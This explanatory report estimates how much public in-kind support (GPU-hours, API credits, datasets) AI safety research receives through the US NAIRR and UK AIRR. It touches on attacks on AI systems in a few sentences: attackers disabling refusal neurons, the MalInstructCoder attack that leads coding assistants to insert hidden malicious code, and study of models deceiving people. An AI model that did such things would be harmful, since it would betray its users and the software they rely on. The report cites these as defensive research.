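# Counting computer time, model access and data as public support for AI safety research

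## What in-kind support is and why funding tallies miss it

In-kind support is help that a funder gives as goods or services instead of money. For AI safety research, the work of making AI systems less likely to cause harm, it mostly consists of computer time, access to commercial AI models, and datasets. Governments provide much of it, often together with technology companies. In the United States, much of it comes through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. In the United Kingdom, it comes through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a publicly funded group of AI supercomputers. Tallies of AI safety spending usually add up grants and contracts, so they miss some or all of this support. Counting it also requires decisions that counting a cash grant does not, such as what an hour of computer time is worth and whether a government or a company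 paid for it.

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) retrained three openly available language models to refuse harmful requests even after an attacker has disabled the artificial neurons most involved in refusing. The group, from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas, used two Nvidia H100 data-centre chips and averaged its results over ten runs. The paper's acknowledgements mention two awards from the NAIRR Pilot, the scheme's trial phase, and no cash grant. NAIRR awards provide resources such as computer time and, according to UCR Research Computing's guide *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, free credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher can therefore carry out a safety project with public support without receiving any money, and a search for the project in a grants database may find nothing.

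Compute means processing power, here mostly time on the specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) that train and run AI models. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page uses "compute capacity" to include storage as well. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one chip used for one hour. An allocation is the amount of compute or credits that a scheme grants a project for a fixed period. Applicants have to justify the amount they want, and NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* page recommends that they estimate their GPU-hours and name the types of chip their programs have already run on. The type matters because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. API credits are prepaid units for sending queries to a company's AI model over the internet, through an application programming interface (API). Researchers need them most for frontier models, the most capable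 general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies usually keep on their own servers.

### What safety experiments use

Some safety questions require training a model repeatedly. *No Safe Dose* (2026) examines how unsafe pictures in the training data affect what an image generator produces, which can't be determined by inspecting one finished generator. The team trained models from scratch in 21 runs, varying the data, the component that reads the user's text, the random starting point or the size of the model. These runs took about 2,600 of the roughly 3,400 GPU-hours in the original experiments, all on H100s. Follow-up work took another 2,900 GPU-hours on GB200s, a newer chip, so those hours can't be added directly to the H100 hours.

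Other experiments need no training but do need somebody else's model. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents that operate a computer notice safety problems while planning long tasks. Its developers ran Llama and Qwen models on their own four-chip server, using 672 GPU-hours, but had to pay intermediaries for queries to GPT, Gemini and Claude. An agent could take up to 100 steps in each trial, and the API bill came to about RMB 5,000, roughly $700. That is cheap, but the team could not verify exactly which version of a model had answered, and this limits how well anyone can repeat the test. Access that a government arranges directly with a company might therefore be worth more to a researcher than its price suggests.

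Datasets save a different kind of work. Gao and colleagues did not have to write their 1,500 harmful and harmless training queries or their test questions, because they took them from two public datasets. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a test set, with a section on safety, for reward models, which score another model's answers during training. A group that downloads the finished test needs only the computer time to run it, which was about 30 GPU-hours for 160 models, while all the experiments for the paper took 55,000.

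University researchers have little compute of their own. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. The original image experiments would have taken five weeks on four H100s running day and night, which is slow but feasible. *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models for studying how such models memorise their training text, took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, which would have been nearly six years of work for four of them.

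### A working definition of safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) distinguishes safety research from capability research by purpose. Safety research is meant to reduce the risk that AI models do harm, whereas capability research is meant to produce more powerful models and improve the techniques for building them. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for its first call, *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, provide an official list of safety research topics. They gave preference to projects that test and verify AI systems, make them more reliable while controlling bias, make them easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy, harden them against attack, or help ensure that they respect societal values and safety guarantees.

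AI safety research aims mainly to find out whether AI systems could cause harm, or to make that harm less likely. It includes testing systems for dangerous behaviour, working out how they function internally, defending them against misuse and attack, and getting them to act as people intend. People disagree about what counts. A more accurate model is often safer and nearly always more capable, which blurs the line between safety research and other AI research. Some researchers would also reserve "safety" for catastrophic risks and leave bias and privacy to other fields.

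### Gaps in the funding records

A typical safety paper draws on several kinds of support. *DOG-DPO* (2026), on safety training for language models, acknowledges three NSF awards, awards from Amazon, Nvidia and the Foresight Institute, two allocations on an American research supercomputer, and NAIRR. The allocations came through ACCESS, a programme that distributes time on such machines, which the paper says is funded by five more NSF grants. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists the same five grants, although its team used different allocations on a different machine, because those grants fund ACCESS as a whole. An analyst who tallies funding by grant number can either leave the five grants out and miss the computer time, or count the cost of the whole national service towards every paper that used it. Neither method gives the useful figure, which is the value of the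 hours that one project received. Each allocation has its own number, but it is not a grant number, and the papers give no monetary value for it.

According to the call text reproduced by Granted AI, a website for finding grants, NAIRR publishes each project's title, abstract, and lead investigator's name and affiliation, but not its monetary value. The companies that contribute to NAIRR also don't use a common unit: NSF lists $20 million in credits from Microsoft, a million GPU-hours from another partner, and access to Anthropic's Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.

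Public accounts record the money that buys the machines as infrastructure spending. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, puts the investment behind AIRR's first stage at £250 million. These computers serve many fields, and a government ordering one cannot know how many hours safety researchers will use. Contract data also miss this support. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* tracks the funds US agencies have committed to AI, which it puts at $675 million in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2026. A free allocation to a university laboratory adds nothing to either number, because the agency signs no contract to pay the laboratory.

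### The calculation

Anyone who wants to put a money value on in-kind support has to settle four things, and can then multiply:

**value counted = quantity used × unit price × safety share × public share**

The quantity used is the number of GPU-hours or other units that a project consumed, which can be less than its allocation. The unit price is the value of one unit, based on either a supplier's published price or what the provider spent. The safety share is the fraction of the use that counts as AI safety research. The public share is the fraction of the value that public money paid for. API credits that a company states in dollars already combine quantity and price, so those two don't need to be multiplied.

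A hypothetical laboratory receives an allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours and uses them all. An analyst prices the hours at $2 each, judges that 60 per cent of the work was safety research, and finds that the government paid half the cost and a chip company paid the other half. The public support counted is 50,000 × $2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = $30,000. Each of the other rows in this table changes one factor.

| What changes | GPU-hours | Price | Safety share | Public share | Value counted |
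|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50,000 | $2 | 60% | 50% | $30,000 |
| The laboratory leaves a fifth of its hours unused | 40,000 | $2 | 60% | 50% | $24,000 |
| The counter uses a higher price | 50,000 | $5 | 60% | 50% | $75,000 |
| The counter defines safety more narrowly | 50,000 | $2 | 20% | 50% | $10,000 |
| The government paid the whole cost | 50,000 | $2 | 60% | 100% | $60,000 |

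Disagreements over price, definition and share compound because these factors multiply. For the same laboratory and the same hours, the estimate ranges from $10,000 with the low price, narrow definition and half share to $150,000 with the high price, broad definition and full share.

*Hubble* raises all of these difficulties. The quantity is clear: 200,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 64 chips, or about 130 days of continuous running. The price is harder to set, because the chips were in Nvidia's commercial cloud and the researchers did not pay the commercial rate. The safety share could be anything from a small fraction to the whole, because memorisation bears on privacy, which is on NAIRR's list of safety aims, but also on copyright and the basic science of how language models learn. The public share is the hardest of the four to determine. The time came under a NAIRR compute grant, which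 suggests public money, but the acknowledgements also thank Nvidia for supporting it. An NSF grant and a gift from an Amazon-backed centre also helped pay for the project. A search of federal grants would find the NSF grant but miss the 200,000 GPU-hours.

### Who uses the totals, and what goes wrong

Legislators and ministers want totals when they decide whether to renew or enlarge a scheme. In November 2026 the British government published an evaluation of AIRR, which had by then supported 414 projects at 43 universities. Salmon reports that the government published with it an estimate that the country's public spending on AI compute returns six pounds for every pound spent. The estimate covers all AI compute, so a parliamentary committee interested in safety would need a separate count.

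Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026) reports that Canada's main safety research programme awarded $2.4 million in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts total support for its Alignment Project at £27 million, from backers that include governments, companies and charities. A funder looking for gaps cannot tell from cash totals like these whether researchers are short of money or short of computers.

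Researchers also compare countries, using tools such as the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and its entry for AIRR, OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), lists a £1 billion commitment to expand the scheme. Leaving out in-kind support can badly distort such comparisons. Suppose one country gives its safety researchers $10 million in grants, of which they spend $6 million on renting computers, and another gives $4 million in grants and $6 million worth of time on a state supercomputer. The researchers can do much the same work in both countries, yet a tally of grants makes the first look two and a half times as generous. If the first country later built a supercomputer and cut its grants by the value of the computer time it provided,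 the tally would show a sharp fall in its support for safety research.

The hours themselves are also worth counting because compute given to one use is unavailable to others. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats safety research, capability research and serving customers as competing uses of the same chips. On that view, the share of compute that goes to safety is a measure of how seriously an organisation takes it. The argument is about AI companies, but it also applies to a public supercomputer with a queue of users.

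It is just as easy to overvalue in-kind support. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British safety researchers computing worth $50 million a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The headline of Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) called this an investment, which most readers would take to mean cash. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) specified that the support is capacity, not grant payments, and that Nvidia has yet to settle which British cloud companies will supply it and on what terms. At face value, one year of the pledge is more than the Alignment Project's whole £27 million. But unless the terms with the cloud companies bring in public money, none of the pledge belongs in a count of what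 the British government spends.

Even a correct price for in-kind support can mislead readers who treat it as cash. A laboratory can spend a million dollars in cash on staff, chip rental or both, but it can use a million dollars' worth of GPU-hours only to run programs, and it still needs money to pay the people who write them.

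## What the US National AI Research Resource gives to safety projects

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers computer time, AI models, datasets, software and training. It doesn't provide cash, so the NAIRR Pilot expects applicants to have other funding for the research itself. Some of the computing comes from supercomputers that federal agencies already fund, and some from companies that have pledged capacity. Researchers apply for both through one website.

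### From the 2020 Act to the operations center

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to set up a task force to study whether a shared national resource for AI research was feasible and how the country could build and sustain it. According to NSF, the task force started in June 2021 and held eleven public meetings. In its final report, in January 2023, it proposed building NAIRR in phases and suggested starting with a pilot, as Bates recounts in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

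Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, gave NSF 90 days to launch that pilot, and NSF did so in January 2024. The pilot's first call for projects shared the order's theme of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health lead a branch called NAIRR Secure, for research on sensitive data such as medical records. Other federal agencies contribute machines, data or expertise, as do 28 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations.

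The pilot had no permanent organisation behind it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended creating one, and that September NSF invited bids to run a NAIRR Operations Center. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead it, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Mann Bruch, 2026). The two centres will build and run a single national website for NAIRR, coordinate the organisations that supply computers and data, train and help users, and gradually take over the pilot's work.

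The $35 million pays only for operations. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out spending it on the center's own research projects, on buying or running the machines that researchers use, or on competitions to select and fund new resources. Counting the award as computer time in a tally of safety funding would therefore be wrong, because it is closer to overhead for giving researchers access to other people's machines. NSF will review the center after two years and may renew the award for another five.

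Safety is less prominent in NAIRR now than it was at launch. NSF's four goals for the scheme are speeding up discovery, training a workforce, making more and better use of public and private AI resources, and advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust". Ashley Atkins, the center's deputy director, told Mann Bruch that its work is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Safety researchers can still apply, but they share the resource with biologists, engineers and climate scientists.

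NAIRR's legal basis may also change. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes a 2025 bill that would let NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, is one of NAIRR's partners.

### How many projects, and how much money

NSF's latest count, from September 2026, is more than 800 research projects since 2024. Mann Bruch gives about 900 "research teams and educators" for the same period. The figures probably differ because the second includes teaching. In March 2026, NAIRR's home page listed more than 670 research projects and, separately, 67 classroom awards, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Adding a similar number of classroom awards to NSF's 800 projects gives nearly 900.

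The scheme had 35 projects in May 2024 and more than 150 awards by late that year, including some for education. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports over 250 research projects after the first twelve months. But the awards differ so much in size that the number of projects is a poor guide to the amount of computing. The biochemist David Baker received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to model how proteins interact, while the *Hubble* team received 200,000 GPU-hours.

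NAIRR's budget is harder to find than its project count. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the agency's budget request for the 2026 financial year, lists $635.65 million in AI spending for 2024 and requests $655.23 million for 2026. NSF promises there to keep supporting the NAIRR pilot, but the table divides spending by directorate and doesn't list the pilot separately. AI spending in the computing directorate, whose infrastructure office oversees NAIRR, would fall from $342 million to $285 million over the same period, although total AI spending would rise. NSF also warns that the figures may overlap with those for other topics. For 2027, NSF (2026) again requested $655.23 million for AI.

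The infrastructure office's spending is a better basis for comparison. The office spent $249 million in the 2025 financial year on about 380 awards of all kinds, according to an NSF presentation (2026). The operations center will cost an average of $7 million a year, less than 3 per cent of that. The $249 million excludes NSF's largest new academic supercomputer, Horizon in Texas, because NSF pays for it from a separate account for major equipment. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, expects the facility that houses Horizon to provide large-scale computing to NAIRR users.

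NAIRR needed little new money at first because NSF built the pilot on machines it was already funding. One of these is Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NSF pays for Delta under an award that covers users in every field.

A NAIRR total could easily include two related NSF programmes by mistake. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reports that NSF has launched a $100 million programme that will initially support ten regional AI infrastructure hubs. NSF has also awarded $83 million for data systems. NAIRR's operations center will coordinate with both, and the hubs grew out of discussions about expanding NAIRR. Adding them to the center's award would give $218 million, more than six times what NSF has committed to running NAIRR.

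### How a researcher gets an allocation

The process begins with a call for projects. In the first call, in early 2024, safe, secure and trustworthy AI was the main theme, and NAIRR considered projects in health, the environment and other fields only "secondarily". The second call, which opened on 6 May 2024, was much broader. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* reproduces the call's thirteen focus areas. Eight cut across fields, such as using AI for scientific discovery, and five concern particular domains. The five domains are "societally-relevant research on AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy"; cancer treatment; manufacturing; the environment; and farming, water and power systems. Safety projects therefore still fitted the call, but no longer had priority over projects in areas such as cancer treatment.

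Researchers and educators at American universities, non-profits and government bodies can apply, and so can startups and small businesses that hold federal grants. The description of the project can be no longer than three pages. Under the instructions for the first call, it had to cover:

- the scientific goal, the timetable, and where the team would publish its results;
- the approximate number of GPU-hours or similar units, and how they divided into separate computations;
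- whether the work could run in a commercial cloud or on several machines;
- the storage, datasets and software that the project needed;
- a preferred machine and a second choice;
- any help the team wanted from the provider's staff;
- the team's qualifications, the systems it had recently used, and the citizenship of everyone who needed an account, since some machines are at federal sites with access restrictions.

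Asking applicants to list computations separately makes their estimates easier to check. *No Safe Dose*, for example, could have requested 21 training runs of about 125 GPU-hours each. A reviewer could then question the number of runs or the length of each run, which a single total of 2,600 GPU-hours would not allow.

NAIRR sets no upper limit on a request, but applicants must justify it based on the project's nature, scientific significance and computing needs. If reviewers like a project but the requested machine has too little time available, NAIRR moves the project to other machines as far as they have room. The team may therefore use a different machine from the one named in its application, which matters to anyone pricing the hours.

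Staff from several participating sites read the applications. In the first call, they judged how well a project fitted the theme, whether it was ready to start, whether the method was feasible, whether it needed advanced computing, and the team's experience and resource estimate. None of these criteria required a dollar value for the request. Reviews run monthly. University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) shows that in May 2024, applicants who met the deadline on the 15th could expect a decision by the end of that month. Under NAIRR's more recent guidance, they can expect one by the end of the following month.

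Awards in the first call were for projects of up to six months, but from May 2024 they ran for twelve months. Under the first call's rules, lead investigators had to submit short updates after one month and three months, and a three-page final report. All results had to be open and publishable, and researchers who expected to make commercial inventions had to arrange terms directly with the computing centres.

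NAIRR's home page links to a public list of awards and a map. An analyst can use the abstracts that NAIRR publishes to sort projects by subject, although some will be hard to classify. However, each team estimates its GPU-hours in its application and describes its work in its final report, and the NAIRR Pilot did not commit to publishing either document.

For some awards, a company offers resources for topics announced in advance. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits through a NAIRR track called Deep Partnerships. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* lists the topics as drug discovery, new materials, and chip design using "trustworthy agentic systems". Safety was not a separate topic, though a chip-design team might do some work on reliability.

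### The first round and some safety awards

On 6 May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects. Of these, 27 received time on NSF-funded systems and eight on systems supported by the Department of Energy, according to the department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). The NSF systems included Delta and machines in Texas and Pittsburgh, and NCSA reported that most of the 27 projects went to Delta. The Department of Energy systems included Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a set of experimental AI machines at Argonne National Laboratory.

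Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the director of NSF, said that reviewers had judged 50 projects positively but that there weren't enough resources to support them all, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

The call emphasised safe and trustworthy AI, but the winning projects varied widely. Some dealt with privacy or the safety and security of language models. Others mapped damage to permafrost from satellite images, identified farm pests, or built a general model for aquatic science. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*, the three projects at Argonne covered fast approximations of large simulations, tools for climate research, and trustworthy AI for science. Stanford's awards went to robotics and to computer vision in hospitals. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects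 Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) called them "NSF grants", though the teams received access to computers. Anyone compiling a list of grants from university news pages could easily record such an award as cash.

One first-round award is plainly safety research and has a published amount. Chinmay Hegde, an engineer at New York University, received 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, according to NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. His team works on models that interpret both pictures and text, which a self-driving vehicle might use. Retraining such a model to follow safety rules is expensive, so the team planned to edit its internal parameters directly to keep its behaviour within specified safety constraints and make it reflect social values. The team hoped this would help especially where training data are scarce, as with autonomous vehicles in construction,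 mining and farming.

To use 50,000 GPU-hours in six months, a first-round project would have to keep about eleven GPUs running day and night. The same work would take about 17 months on the four GPUs that a typical academic can use at once. The award was therefore large enough to change what a university group could attempt, at least if the GPUs were comparable.

The work done under later safety awards is easier to describe than the amount of resources they provided. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features a project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette on the security of AI coding assistants, which write software from instructions. The researchers built an attack called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate an assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output looked normal. They found that attackers can target the AI system itself, as well as the software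 it produces. NSF says the team used NAIRR's high-performance computers but doesn't name the machine or state how many hours they used.

The same review covers the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, a service that will let researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models. It uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, another supercomputer at the Illinois centre. Much safety research depends on this kind of access. Because the service is shared, one allocation could support many projects that never apply to NAIRR themselves and might not mention it in their papers. NSF does not state the number of hours for this award either.

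Doctoral students at the University of Utah also use DeltaAI, according to Bates. They test whether language models remain accurate, reliable and trustworthy after compression, which makes a model cheaper to run. Small organisations are likely to choose compressed models for this reason, so a loss of reliability could affect many users. The amount of computer time is missing here too.

### What companies and charities pledged

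All 35 first-round projects ran on systems that NSF or the Department of Energy funds or supports. Companies and charities have also contributed resources, and NSF lists what each of the 28 partners committed during the pilot. The table does not combine commitments measured in different units.

| Partner | Dollars | GPU-hours | People or projects served | Items with no separate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
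| Nvidia | $30 million | – | – | Software licences, workshops |
| Microsoft | $20 million | – | – | Tools for trustworthy AI |
| Datavant | $2.6 million | – | – | – |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million | – | 20,000 students | – |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million | – | – | Help with digitising datasets |
| OpenMined | Up to $0.5 million | – | – | Privacy software |
| Omidyar Network | $0.5 million | – | – | Co-sponsorship of workshops |
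| Voltage Park | – | 1,000,000 | – | Storage, staff time |
| EleutherAI | – | 100,000 | – | Help with training models |
| Amazon Web Services | – | – | At least 20 projects | Cloud credits |
| Hugging Face | – | – | 100 compute grants | Leaderboards for models and datasets |
| Anthropic | – | – | 10 researchers | Access to Claude |
| Groq | – | – | Up to 10 teams | Access to its chips |
| Cerebras | – | – | – | Up to four exaflops of computing, staff time |
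| IBM | – | – | – | Safety and trust datasets, scientific models |
| MLCommons | – | – | – | Platform and benchmarks for testing AI |
| Twelve others | – | – | – | Software, models, data, training |
| **Sum** | **$57.25 million** | **1.1 million** | **No common unit** | **Not priced** |

Seven partners' pledges in dollars add up to $57.25 million, 87 per cent of it from Nvidia and Microsoft. This is an upper estimate, because OpenAI and OpenMined pledged "up to" certain amounts. The total also covers different kinds of help. Nvidia attributes $24 million of its $30 million to computing on its own cloud service, which is probably where the *Hubble* team's hours came from. Datavant's $2.6 million is for linking health records without revealing identities and Vocareum's $2.4 million is for classrooms, so neither would be much use to a laboratory studying how language models behave.

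OpenAI was the only partner to set aside part of its dollar pledge for safety. It offered up to $1 million in credits for research on "AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts", less than 2 per cent of the total for all the dollar pledges. The rest of its pledge, up to $250,000, is for applied research and teaching at historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve minorities. The $1 million is a poor estimate of what safety researchers received from the partners, because they may have redeemed less than that from OpenAI and could also apply for general resources such as Microsoft's credits or Nvidia's cloud.

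A company's reputation does not reliably show what its pledge was for. Anthropic does a good deal of safety research, but its pledge was for climate research. IBM, which is less known for safety work, promised datasets and benchmarks for evaluating the safety and trustworthiness of AI. Several federal agencies made similar contributions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency offered tools for making AI systems robust against attack, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology offered expertise in testing. NSF's list gives no dollar value for any of this help, though a safety group might value a good test set more than a modest amount of computer time.

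The $57.25 million does not include the GPU-hours. Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged a million hours on H100 chips, enough to keep 114 chips running for a year. NSF expected researchers to use that time in science, engineering, health, climate and other fields. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offered its 100,000 hours for an effort to train a general model for science, so little of that time is likely to count as safety research.

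Other pledges can't be converted into either unit. Cerebras, a chip maker, offered up to four exaflops, or four billion billion calculations a second. This is a speed, so an analyst would also need to know how long researchers could use the machines. Amazon's promise to support at least 20 projects could be worth thousands of dollars or millions, depending on their size.

### Pledged, requested and used

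NSF's list of pledges and its announcements about NAIRR don't show how many credits researchers redeemed, how many hours of computing time they used, or what each project's support was worth in dollars. Dividing the pledges by NSF's 800 projects gives about $72,000 per project, but this doesn't reliably estimate each project's support because the pledges include money for students, some credits may have gone unused, and the calculation leaves out the federal supercomputers.

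OpenMined gives one total in hours, the nearly 100 million GPU-hours that researchers had requested by NAIRR's first annual meeting. That is about 90 times what Voltage Park and EleutherAI pledged together. OpenMined takes this as a sign of "massive unmet need", but it is only loose evidence of that, because NAIRR sets no upper limit on requests and applicants who expect their requests to be cut may ask for more than they need. Later in the same article, OpenMined suggests that the figure shows the computing is available and that data are the real obstacle. The figure can't show that computing is available, because requests are evidence only of demand.

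OpenMined also reports that research-intensive universities made 69 per cent of the requests, other universities and colleges 22 per cent, and non-profits 5 per cent. These are shares of requests, not hours, and they don't show how much went to safety or any other subject.

For now, the amounts for individual safety projects come mainly from the researchers and their universities. New York University published Hegde's GPU-hours, and the *Hubble* team reported its own in a paper. The operations center may eventually produce better figures, since NSF requires it to set measures of success for NAIRR and track which resources are available. The most useful addition to the public list of awards would be each project's hours used and credits redeemed.

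## What the UK AI Research Resource and similar schemes provide

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies free time on government-funded supercomputers. Like NAIRR, it provides no money for salaries. NAIRR started with existing American supercomputers and pledges from companies, whereas the British government bought AIRR's main machines specifically for AI. The government also reserves part of AIRR for the AI Security Institute (AISI), its own body for AI safety research. This reserved share matters to safety researchers because AIRR's large calls for projects in 2025 and 2026 did not name safety as a priority.

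### The machines and their cost

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the largest AIRR machine fully in service. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each combining a GPU with a conventional processor, according to the university's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Running every chip nonstop for a year would provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours. Maintenance keeps the real figure lower, but this maximum is useful for judging the size of an allocation. The 200,000 GPU-hours that the *Hubble* team used would be about 0.4 per cent of it, and less after adjusting for the team's older chips.

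The government confirmed the investment in Isambard-AI in late 2023, and the machine opened in July 2025. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* puts the cost at £225 million and reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users after a year. The project count is far higher than the 414 in the government's evaluation of AIRR, probably because it includes companies and government users. The university's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* values each superchip at about £25,000. At that price, the chips would cost roughly £136 million, or 60 per cent of the total, leaving the rest for items such as storage, networking and the data centre.

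The University of Cambridge hosts AIRR's other machines. Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips. It offered a limited early service on about 400 of them in July 2024 and was fully available a year later, according to a parliamentary answer by the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Zenith, which uses AMD chips, began an early-access service in August 2026. Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* reports that the technology department provided £16 million for the Cambridge expansion and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, £20 million.

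Official pages differ on whether Dawn is still part of AIRR. Cambridge University Hospitals describes Zenith as Dawn's replacement, and the UK government now lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith, but the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* lists both Dawn and Zenith as part of AIRR. Anyone adding up AIRR's capacity should check whether Dawn has been retired before counting it. Some of Zenith's time may not belong in an AIRR total either, because Zenith serves two programmes. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* asks users to acknowledge funding from both AIRR and the National Compute Resource.

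Published costs for AIRR differ as well. The £225 million is for Isambard-AI alone. Salmon gives £250 million for AIRR's first stage, while the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gives £300 million for a first phase made up of Isambard-AI and Dawn. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives an expected investment of more than about £350 million in those two machines by 2030, which probably includes running costs. The estimated cost of an hour on Isambard-AI therefore depends partly on which total the analyst uses.

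### The expansion to 2030

The government plans to spend more than £1 billion on making AIRR twenty times as powerful by 2030. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the target as a rise from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops". Exaflops measure computing speed, and AI programs can use less precise arithmetic than most scientific simulations, which chips do much faster. Isambard-AI reaches 21 exaflops on AI work but about 0.2 on traditional scientific computing.

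If the chips in 2030 were on average four times as fast as today's, AIRR would need only five times as many GPU-hours to meet the target of a twentyfold rise in speed. Counting GPU-hours alone would then make the expansion look much smaller than it was.

Most of the money will go on a new machine. In DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the department invited organisations to offer a site for a £750 million supercomputer that combines several kinds of chip. The first part should open in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029–30 financial year. DSIT has divided the budget as follows:

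- £150 million for new types of chip designed for inference, which means running a trained model;
- £250 million for further specialised hardware;
- £350 million for hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and related infrastructure.

The emphasis on inference could suit safety researchers, who often need to run a finished model many thousands of times to see how it behaves. DSIT will decide who can use the machine, whichever organisation hosts it.

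The government has also promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. That is a separate project for science in general, funded on top of the £1 billion for AIRR. AIRR is adding a cloud service, which lets the government rent capacity from companies instead of building it.

### Routes for researchers and companies

Two routes to computer time on the AI Research Resource have no closing date. The Gateway route offers universities, companies and other organisations up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. It is for people who are new to AI supercomputers or want to test their programs before asking for more time. UKRI says the Rapid Access route gives small and medium-sized companies 20,000 GPU-hours over three months to develop AI products before launch.

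A Gateway award is enough for some complete safety studies. The original experiments for *No Safe Dose* took about 3,400 GPU-hours on H100s, which are similar to the GPUs in Isambard-AI. *Hubble* would have needed twenty Gateway awards. For work on that scale, researchers have to apply to a call with a deadline and priority areas.

DSIT held the first of these calls in June 2025. It was open for about a week and sought short projects from researchers at universities and public research organisations. In November, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) invited much larger projects under the government's strategy for using AI in science. The Innovator call, which closed in January 2026, offered a total of two million GPU-hours, according to UKRI, and its themes came from the government's general aims. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to eight million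 GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

| Route or call | Who could apply | Amount per project | Priority areas | Safety named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Universities, companies, other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | None; for first use and testing | No |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 GPU-hours | None; for product development | No |
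| Launch call, June 2025 | Universities and public research organisations | Not specified | Fundamental AI research, especially embodied AI; biosciences; materials discovery; defence and national security | No |
| AI for Science, November 2025 | Universities, research organisations, charities, companies | 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours | Materials; nuclear fusion; medical research; engineering biology; quantum technologies; AI-driven discovery | No |
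| Innovator, closed January 2026 | Universities, companies, other organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | Themes including economic growth, the NHS, safer streets, opportunity and clean energy | No |
| AI open access, closed July 2026 | Universities, companies, public bodies, other organisations | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | The same six areas as in November 2025 | No |
| Cloud pilot, July 2026 | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to £400,000 in credits | None; scored on national benefit and other criteria | No |

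Safety researchers could still apply to most of these calls. In June 2025 a project on how language models come to deceive people might have fitted under fundamental AI research, and one on AI-assisted cyberattacks under national security. The 2026 open call was harder to fit. Its broadest area, AI for scientific discovery, included new algorithms and software tools, but the call was for work that uses AI to advance science, while safety researchers usually study the AI system itself. Reviewers also scored each proposal on how well it matched the priority areas, so a good safety project could lose marks for its subject.

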